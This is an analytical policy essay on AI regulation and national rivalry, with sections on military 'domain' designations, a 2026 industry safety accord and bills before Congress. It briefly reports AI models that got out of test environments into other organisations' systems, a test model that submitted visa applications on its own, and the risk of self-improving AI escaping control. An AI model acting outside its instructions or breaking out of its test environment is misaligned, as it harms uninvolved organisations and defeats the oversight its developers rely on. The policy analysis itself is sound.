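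The American institute changed more, and the changes began before it was renamed CAISI. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new agreement for its outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The institute's best-known publications had been tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, conducted with the British institute. That September it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

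That is useful to anyone choosing a model, but a study that ranks American models above Chinese ones doesn't show the public whether the American models are safe enough to release. CAISI still tests American models, some of them in classified settings.

### The argument from rivalry

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that America should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same month, the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure never became law. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing had already included a similar argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

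Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects these examples and calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". The argument behind it has four premises:

1. The state that leads in AI gains a lasting and decisive advantage.
2. Safety rules slow the leader by enough to matter.
3. Rivals will not slow down in return.
4. Being first adds more to a country's security than hurried, lightly regulated AI takes away.

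If all four premises are true, safety rules endanger national security. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but disputes the first, second and fourth premises.

### How long a lead lasts

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment, yet its lead still shrank. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads, as researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models, and catching up gets cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost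 $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

The figures show that rivals catch up quickly, but they probably exaggerate how close the two countries were. No model can score above 100 percent on MMLU, so the gap in scores has to shrink as both countries' models get near the top, even if one country's models are still far better at harder work. A country can also lead in computing capacity. Abiri takes the tenfold difference in computing from an article by Lennart Heim of RAND, who argued that this capacity is America's real advantage. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is still ahead.

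A more serious reply is that if a model could do most of the work of designing its successor, a six-month lead might grow instead of shrinking, and Abiri's 2024 data would be a poor guide. Abiri concedes that giving up safeguards could be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits. But a model that builds its own successor with little human help is the most likely to escape control. This reply therefore strengthens the first premise but weakens the fourth.

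### Which rules slow anyone down

On the second premise, Abiri relies heavily on environmental law. A review of the research found that pollution rules generally had little effect on competitiveness, and Abiri credits emissions standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is limited because every company that sells cars in a market has to meet that market's standards, whereas China's armed forces do not have to meet American standards for AI.

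How much civilian oversight reduces a country's lead over its rivals depends on the rule. Suppose the United States leads by eight months. A test that delays each release by a month cuts the lead in released models to seven months, but the delay need not accumulate, because the developer can train its next model during the test. A rule that made all American progress 10 percent slower would eventually eliminate the lead, though this would take 80 months if nothing else changed. A duty to report accidents would take some staff time and have almost no effect on the lead.

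Most of the rules that politicians have attacked by citing the race are more like the accident report than the 10 percent slowdown. But some newer proposals are meant to slow development, so the second premise is true of them, and their supporters have to challenge the argument on the other three premises.

### What rivals do

Chinese leaders also talk about a race. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, which fits the third premise. But they kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls, so Chinese developers still had to do more before a release than American developers did. These rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information, so they are only weak evidence that China would slow down to prevent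 accidents.

Abiri's evidence on the spread of AI also bears on the third premise. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, they will have less to copy if the American companies slow down. They might still overtake, but they would advance more slowly than they do while following. Anyone who says that China copies everything within months should therefore expect American restraint to slow China somewhat.

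### What being first is worth

Abiri sorts the dangers of light regulation by when they might arrive. Cyberattacks and mass disinformation come first, then help with biological weapons, then general AI systems that people cannot control. One safeguard against the biological danger is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a virus from a model's instructions. Screening protects Americans without slowing AI developers, so a country would gain no advantage in a race by abandoning it.

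For other rules there is a real trade-off. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident by Δp and raises the chance of losing the lead by Δq. If the accident would do harm C and losing the lead would do harm L, the rule is worth having when

Δp × C > Δq × L

A rule that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent but raised the chance of losing the lead from 20 percent to 22 percent would be worthwhile if catastrophe were more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Nobody knows the true numbers, but people who use the argument from rivalry often discuss only the risk of losing the lead.

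The argument from rivalry fails as a general case against safety rules. It is stronger against a rule that slows only American frontier AI development, especially if a short lead would be very valuable.

### Deterrence instead of a race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept the first premise but oppose a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they argue that if one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would spy on the project and then secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the project's power supply or bomb its data centres.

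The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Since each side can wreck the other's project, neither gains by rushing for dominance. They think sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make more chips at home.

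Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, were among the first to point out a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see. A state that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to act beforehand, on a guess about what the project will become. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. From outside, a data centre training a decisive model looks much like one training a better chatbot, and the crucial advance might be a new algorithm that needs no new buildings. A government that guesses wrong could start a war over a project that posed no such danger. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is still the best option available, which may be true even if it is unreliable.

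The strategy does identify a risk that the argument from rivalry leaves out. A government that announces a race for AI dominance gives its rivals a reason to sabotage its data centres. If they believe the announcement, the government may be less safe than if it had said nothing.

### When security officials take the risk more seriously

Defence reasoning can also help safety. Defence planners prepare for wars that may never happen, whereas civilian regulators often wait for evidence of harm. Planners also know things that a civilian tester cannot, such as which details of a nerve agent are hard for an amateur to get right.

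The security argument may have saved the American institute. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived with a narrower mandate centred on weapons and cyberattacks. The classified testing that the NSA helps to run has reportedly kept several models off the market, which no civilian AI agency has done.

In October 2026 President Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders told AI companies that "a failure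 to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Security institutions have little experience with models that act outside their instructions, as this one did.

The arrangement has a serious flaw, though. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is one of the task force's vice chairs and is to build the system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A company that reports a weakness would be telling one of its biggest potential customers, and Anthropic would be telling an opponent in court. Companies might well delay embarrassing reports. A civilian office could receive the reports instead and pass on the ones the Pentagon needs.

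Security officials are also better placed to notice threats from outside than threats from their own government. An intelligence chief, for example, is badly placed to police the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

### The September accord

The task force also oversees a pledge that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The heads of Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

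The pledge quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to monitoring what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team must check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

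The first part includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this promise to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems.

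The structure closely resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial auditors are also bound by law, and after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect them. The AI pledge has no such body. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The four layers include no publication of the results, no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for ignoring the auditor.

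Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". According to the pledge, it may make sense to turn the measures into law one day.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The schedule is quick by government standards, and having dates makes the pledge easier to check. But auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that missed every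 deadline would break no law.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three bills in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
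|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Its sponsors had outlined it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

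None of this is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Schiff blames Congress for letting social media companies regulate themselves and calls for independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

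Rivalry can also be an argument for regulation. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, he promised it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The argument is that one national set of rules is easier for companies than fifty state ones. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

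If the regulator were in Commerce, companies and the public could challenge its rules much more easily than if it were in the Pentagon or the NSA. A civilian agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, but federal law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this procedure. Commerce also has less at stake as a buyer. If its evaluators found that a model gave unreliable advice about military targets, their department would not be waiting to use that model.

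Choosing Commerce would not remove the influence of rivalry. The department promotes American business and runs the export controls that keep advanced chips from China. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he promised to free innovators from its standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, a commerce secretary who shared his views would decide whether to halt a model. The department would still need the intelligence agencies' help to test for some weapons risks. Because the bills regulate developers, they would have little effect on how a regional command uses Maven.

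The United States faced a similar choice over atomic energy. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running it. Scientists campaigned against the bill, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. The commission built thousands of nuclear weapons under strict secrecy. It also promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split those jobs because they conflicted. Civilian control mattered, but the commission's conflicting duties mattered at least as much, and Commerce would have similar ones. A regulator with a fixed term and no duty to promote the industry would be better able to resist the argument that safety has to wait.

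### Cooperation between rivals

If both sides believe the third premise, each has a reason to avoid commitments. The United States and China still signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but Abiri points out that its only firm commitment was to meet again. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance, but it covered the military decision where a mistake would do the most harm.

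There has been little progress since then. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Other governments have tried to proceed without the United States and China. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and neither did Google or Meta.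 The signatories can still learn from one another's accidents, but the two governments whose rivalry supposedly makes safety rules impossible are free to ignore the agreement.

Rivals do sometimes cooperate on accidents, because neither wants to fight a war by mistake. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, even as they went on building missiles. The United States and China now need a similar agreement on AI. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, as Claude models have broken into other organisations' systems, Chinese officials could easily take it for an attack by US Cyber Command. A direct line would let American officials explain the mistake within the hour, without slowing either country's AI development.

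## How much the framing itself explains

It is hard to tell how much of an institution's response to a military domain comes from the label and how much from the underlying threat. Cyberspace gained a command and a larger budget after the Joint Chiefs listed it as a domain. But foreign hackers were breaking into American networks throughout those years, and the Pentagon would have responded to them whatever it called cyberspace.

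The claim that framing shapes institutions can also become circular. If giving AI a commander and its own budget counts as domain framing, framing can't be the cause of either. A fair test has to separate the label, meaning the word "domain" and any official designation, from the institutions it supposedly produces.

### What each explanation predicts

If threats drive the growth, money and commands should expand after hostile events and shrink when the danger passes, whatever the field is called. The 2008 breach of Central Command's networks fits this well, since Robert Gates ordered Cyber Command to be created the following year.

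A second possibility is that the technology is simply useful. If so, armed forces should buy it once it has worked in a war, and every unit that can use it should want some, but it need not have a separate commander. Armies bought enormous numbers of radios after the First World War without treating radio as a separate kind of warfare.

If rivalry between services drives the framing, they should fight over the label, with the loudest support coming from whichever service expects to run the new domain. Much of the new budget should also be existing funding reassigned to a new owner, as it was in the Space Force's first large request. Joyner, in *Pentagon May Declare Sixth Domain of War, Because Why the Hell Not?*, attributes the domain status of both space and cyberspace to Air Force lobbying.

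The framing explanation has to predict something that the other three explanations do not. If framing has its own effect, a field labelled a military domain should grow faster than, or develop differently from, a similar field that faces the same enemies without the label. Its institutions should copy those built for sea and air even where the work doesn't require it, and they should remain after the alarm that led to their creation has faded. Branch found plenty of copying in the language used for cyberspace, but one labelled field can't show what would have happened without the label.

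Timing gives a little evidence of how much the framing explains. Space had been labeled a domain for 15 years when the Pentagon re-created Space Command in 2019, so the label can't explain why the Pentagon did so then rather than in 2009.

### The sixth domain that the Pentagon turned down

The electromagnetic spectrum is the closest thing to cyberspace that lacks the domain label. Armed forces use it for radio, radar, satellite navigation and jamming. As with cyberspace, every service depends on it, civilians share it, and the Pentagon worries about the same two rivals, China and Russia.

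Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the Navy, argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Imminent Domain* (2012) for treating the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace together as a domain on a par with land, sea, air and space. In December 2015, Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon officials were drafting a policy to recognise the spectrum alone as a sixth domain. The department's chief information officer, Terry Halvorsen, confirmed that his office would study the idea. The next spring, one of his deputies, Major General Sandra Finan, was still recommending that the Pentagon consider it, according to C4ISRNET's *What would it take to declare the electromagnetic spectrum a domain* (2016).

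Some of the opposition to calling the spectrum a domain was conceptual. A Navy captain told Breaking Defense that forces in every domain need the spectrum, which makes it a "critical capability" rather than a domain. People now say much the same about AI. Officials also worried about the label's practical effects. Bryan Clark, a former aide to Greenert, said that it carried "no automatic money" but could start fights over who was in charge. TaoSecurity's *Domain Creep?*, a blog post written in response, objected to creating a domain to fix a bureaucratic muddle.

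In a September 2020 strategy, the Department of Defense (2020) declined to call the electromagnetic spectrum a domain because it considered the spectrum "inseparable from the domains established in joint doctrine". The strategy still describes the spectrum as a "critical battlespace in its own right" and makes "freedom of action" there its central aim. The memo that established Cyber Command had also used the phrase "freedom of action" about cyberspace. So the Pentagon could use nearly all the vocabulary of a domain without calling the spectrum one.

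The electromagnetic spectrum got three strategies in seven years, but no senior official had enough authority to carry them out. GAO's *Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), an audit for Congress, found that by January 2019 the Pentagon had completed three of the 23 recommendations it had drawn up for achieving the goals of its 2013 strategy. When money was short, the services generally paid for their own priorities before shared ones.

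Leadership improved slowly. Congress demanded reforms in 2018, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took charge of a temporary team. A 2021 plan left policy with the chief information officer and gave operations to Strategic Command, according to the trade journal JED (2023). In July 2023 Strategic Command opened a spectrum operations centre under a two-star general. USSTRATCOM (2023) lists the spectrum among the command's responsibilities, alongside nuclear operations and global strike. The centre's director, Major General AnnMarie Anthony, has since reported new courses for planners and exercises with several combatant commands (*General Anthony Highlights Joint EMSO Center's EMSSS Accomplishments*). Cyber operations were also under Strategic Command in the 2000s, but they left it in 2018 under a four-star commander.

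Funding requests for electronic warfare and cyberspace also moved in opposite directions. *U.S. Military Electronic Warfare Program Funding*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), estimated the 2021 request for electronic warfare at about $9.7 billion, almost exactly what the Pentagon had requested for cyberspace a year earlier. But electronic warfare requests fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2022, from $10.1 billion to $9.2 billion, according to CRS's *FY2022 Electronic Warfare Funding Trends* (2021). The cyberspace request had risen to $14.5 billion by 2025, according to CRS's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*.

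This evidence for the label is weaker than it looks. The cyber total includes classified programmes and everyday network security, while the electronic warfare estimates cover only unclassified research and purchases. Part of the fall may also reflect programmes that had finished development. Cyber Command could also borrow the NSA's staff and buildings, an advantage the spectrum never had.

The Navy's budget requests are some evidence that calling something a domain does not attract money by itself. The Navy declared the electromagnetic spectrum a full warfighting domain in October 2018, without waiting for the rest of the Pentagon. Defense One's *Navy declares EMS a full-fledged warfighting domain* (2018) reports that the Navy's chief information officer was to oversee spectrum management and speak for the service on spectrum policy. The Navy's requests for electronic warfare then fell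 steadily from 2020 to 2022, while the Army's stayed about level. This evidence is limited because a declaration by one service is much weaker than one by the Joint Chiefs.

### China merges its forces and splits them again

In December 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force, which combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units from across the armed forces. Xi Jinping dissolved it in April 2024. Its space and cyber branches became separate forces, and a new Information Support Force took over military networks and their defence. All three report to the Central Military Commission, the high command that Xi chairs.

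The Chinese army put outer space and cyberspace in one organisation, which would be hard to explain if domain labels determined how militaries organise. Seven months earlier, a government white paper had named them as two of four separate "critical security domains", along with the seas and nuclear force (Beijing Review, 2015).

The language did not change much when the merger ended, either. In *A Disturbance in the Force*, Dahm (2024) sees the new structure as continuing China's heavy emphasis on controlling information in "multi-domain" operations. A later Communist Party resolution, quoted by Janes, called for "new domain forces with new combat capabilities". If anything, the list of domains has grown. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* describes military writing that adds the deep sea and the cognitive domain.

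Translation makes this evidence less certain. The white paper's word for "domain", *lingyu*, is an ordinary Chinese term for a field or area, and the paper applies it to nuclear force, which is not a place where anyone operates. An English reader could easily read American doctrine into a phrase that meant little more than "important areas".

China's armed forces have not explained the reversal. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* argues that the force was probably always temporary, housing space and cyber units until they could manage on their own. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, doubts this, because China had never set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement and Xi had described the force as lasting. He thinks it had become a nuisance because the space and cyber units went on doing the same work in the same places with little coordination,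 while the headquarters made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. The headquarters may not have told him enough about the spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

Wuthnow's account is more convincing, though he also lacks inside information. It suggests that domains play a modest role. Space and cyber units use different technologies for different purposes, so an organisation that ignored the difference gained little from combining them. China's structure now resembles the American one more closely, probably because the work is similar.

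### Biological threats

Governments can also treat something as a grave security threat without making it a domain. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Within three years Congress had tightened the rules for laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Staff who work with those germs must pass a government security check. Congress had also created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments. The Pentagon spends more than $1 billion a year on a joint programme for chemical and biological defence.

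All of this followed an attack, as the threat explanation predicts. Nobody had to call disease a domain to get the money. Secrecy also increased, but only in some areas. The government classifies its assessments of foreign weapons programmes but leaves most biology open. In late 2011 a federal advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The scientists argued about it in public for months, and journals published both papers after the board changed its mind.

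The health department leads much of US biodefense, and no combatant command exists for biological warfare. The most likely reason is that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before a 1972 treaty banned them. A military that doesn't plan to use a weapon has no units equipped with it for a commander to direct. Biodefense is therefore a better guide to the danger that a frontier model could help an amateur make a weapon, where the government's job is also purely defensive, than to drones, which every large army wants to use.

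Civilian leadership and a treaty did not remove the danger of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

### Restraint in a domain

A country can give space full status as a military domain and still limit what it does there. By April 2022, the United States had designated space a military domain and had a Space Force and a combatant command for it. That month, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the country would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth to hit a satellite.

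The reason was debris. A satellite hit by a missile breaks into thousands of fragments travelling at more than seven kilometres a second, and in higher orbits they can stay in orbit for decades. A Chinese test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. After a Russian test in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules.

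Fragments threaten every country's satellites, including those of the country that fired the missile, but some countries have much more to lose. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted about 5,500 working satellites in spring 2022, of which roughly 3,400 were American, 540 Chinese and 170 Russian. If a test caused $1 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across all satellites, American owners would bear about $630 million of it, Chinese owners about $100 million and Russian owners about $30 million. In reality, exposure varies by orbit, but the difference in losses helps to explain why China and Russia voted against a United Nations resolution opposing such tests that December, while 155 countries voted for it.

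The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It had already destroyed satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, so it had little need to demonstrate the ability again. It can still build the missiles, test them without hitting anything, attack satellites by other means or use the missiles in a war. A later president can drop the pledge without asking Congress.

Domain institutions may even have made restraint easier. The Space Force has to steer its own satellites around debris from anti-satellite tests, so its officers suffer the consequences of a careless test, much as Navy crews do with a bad weld.

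Only some AI accidents create this kind of shared exposure. A drone that mistakes a farm truck for a military one kills people near the truck, but the country that sent it may lose nothing. A program that spreads by itself can also harm the country that released it, as when Russia's NotPetya attack reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into other people's computers could harm the country that was testing it, and an AI that nobody could control would threaten everyone.

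Even so, debris has two features that AI accidents mostly lack. Radar operators in several countries can see the fragments and work out where they came from, whereas people who have read the files still dispute the role of AI in the Minab strike. The act that the missile pledge forbids is also easy to describe. A pledge against "unsafe AI" would be meaningless, but governments could promise not to test self-spreading hacking agents on any machine connected to the public internet. They would give up little, since they can run the same test on a closed network. This pledge would be harder to verify than the one on missiles, because an escaped agent carries no evidence of where it came from.

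### Six cases compared

The budgets in this table cover different years and different kinds of spending, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Case | Designation | Command | Budget | Secrecy | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Domain by 2004 | Abolished in 2002, re-created in 2019 | About $40 billion requested for the Space Force, 2026 | Heavy, eased within the military in 2024 | Pledge against destructive missile tests, 2022 |
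| Cyberspace | Domain by 2004 | Subordinate in 2009, full in 2018 | $14.5 billion requested, 2025 | Heavy, especially for unused exploits | VEP normally favours disclosing flaws, with exemptions |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Refused in 2020, though the Navy declared it in 2018 | Two-star centre under Strategic Command, 2023 | $9.2 billion requested, 2022 | Many plans classified | Civilian regulators and a UN agency set rules on interference |
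| Chinese space and cyber forces | "Critical security domains", 2015 | Merged in 2015, separated in 2024 | No public breakdown | Heavy | Few public details |
| Biological threats | None | None | Over $1 billion a year at the Pentagon, shared with chemical defence | Threat assessments classified, most research open | Treaty ban and strict laboratory rules |
| Drones and military AI | None | AUTOWARCOM, planned for October 2027 | $226 million for DAWG in 2026, $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | DAWG's systems and some model tests classified | Directive on autonomous weapons, standards set by the drone buyer |

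Secrecy appears in every row, so it doesn't depend on designation. It follows from having weapons or knowledge that an enemy could use.

Large budget requests don't depend on domain framing. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the request for DAWG appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, yet nobody had designated drones or autonomy a domain. Ukraine's successes with cheap drones explain the request far better, and party politics explains most of its failure in Congress.

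Safety rules vary with who gets hurt and whether anyone outside the armed forces can object. In 2020, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission, a civilian regulator, let the company Ligado build a network on radio frequencies close to those used by GPS, although the defence secretary protested that this would make GPS less reliable. The commission may have been wrong, but it could overrule the Pentagon because Congress had given it that power decades earlier. No civilian agency has comparable authority over military AI.

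Of the outcomes in the table, having a permanent fighting organisation is the most closely associated with designation. The two fields that the Joint Chiefs designated have four-star commands, while the spectrum has a two-star centre and biology has nothing. But designation isn't necessary, since special operations forces won a command and a budget without it, and autonomous warfare may soon do the same. It probably helps most where a field has no obvious owner and its advocates need a reason to take work away from existing organisations. The officials who avoided the label in 2015 apparently also thought it had an effect, since they feared it would cause turf battles.

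### Few cases, and interested witnesses

Six cases are too few to separate four explanations, particularly when five of the six are mainly American and share the same Congress and military services. The cases also influence one another, since advocates of a cyber service point to the Space Force and AUTOWARCOM's planners can copy Cyber Command.

The most relevant records are often secret. Because of the pandemic, GAO's auditors read only unclassified documents on the electromagnetic spectrum. Pentagon officials assured them that the classified documents would not significantly change their findings. That may be true, but those officials worked for the department being audited.

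People who use the word "domain" also tend to want a particular change in policy or spending. Epirus' *America must adopt a Sixth Domain of warfare doctrine*, a sponsored article on the Breaking Defense website, calls attacks by swarms of cheap, increasingly autonomous machines the sixth domain. It argues that these swarms will overwhelm ordinary defences, which shoot down one target at a time. It recommends "one-to-many" defences and either a new military service or dedicated purchasing offices. Epirus makes one such defence, Leonidas, a microwave weapon that disables many drones at once.

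The company may be right about drones despite its interest. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, which the article describes at length, was a real warning. But the article isn't evidence that domain language drives drone spending, because it appeared after the attack and after the Pentagon had begun to reorganise its drone programmes. Both the spectrum and drone swarms have now been called the "sixth domain", which suggests that the term is often little more than a claim that something deserves more money.

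Europe may eventually provide a better test. Spain and Poland have added a cognitive domain to NATO's five, while most of their allies face the same Russian propaganda but have not added one. Over the next ten years, researchers could compare what these countries spend on countering it and whom they put in charge. They would still have to account for the possibility that Spain and Poland adopted the label because they already cared more about the problem.
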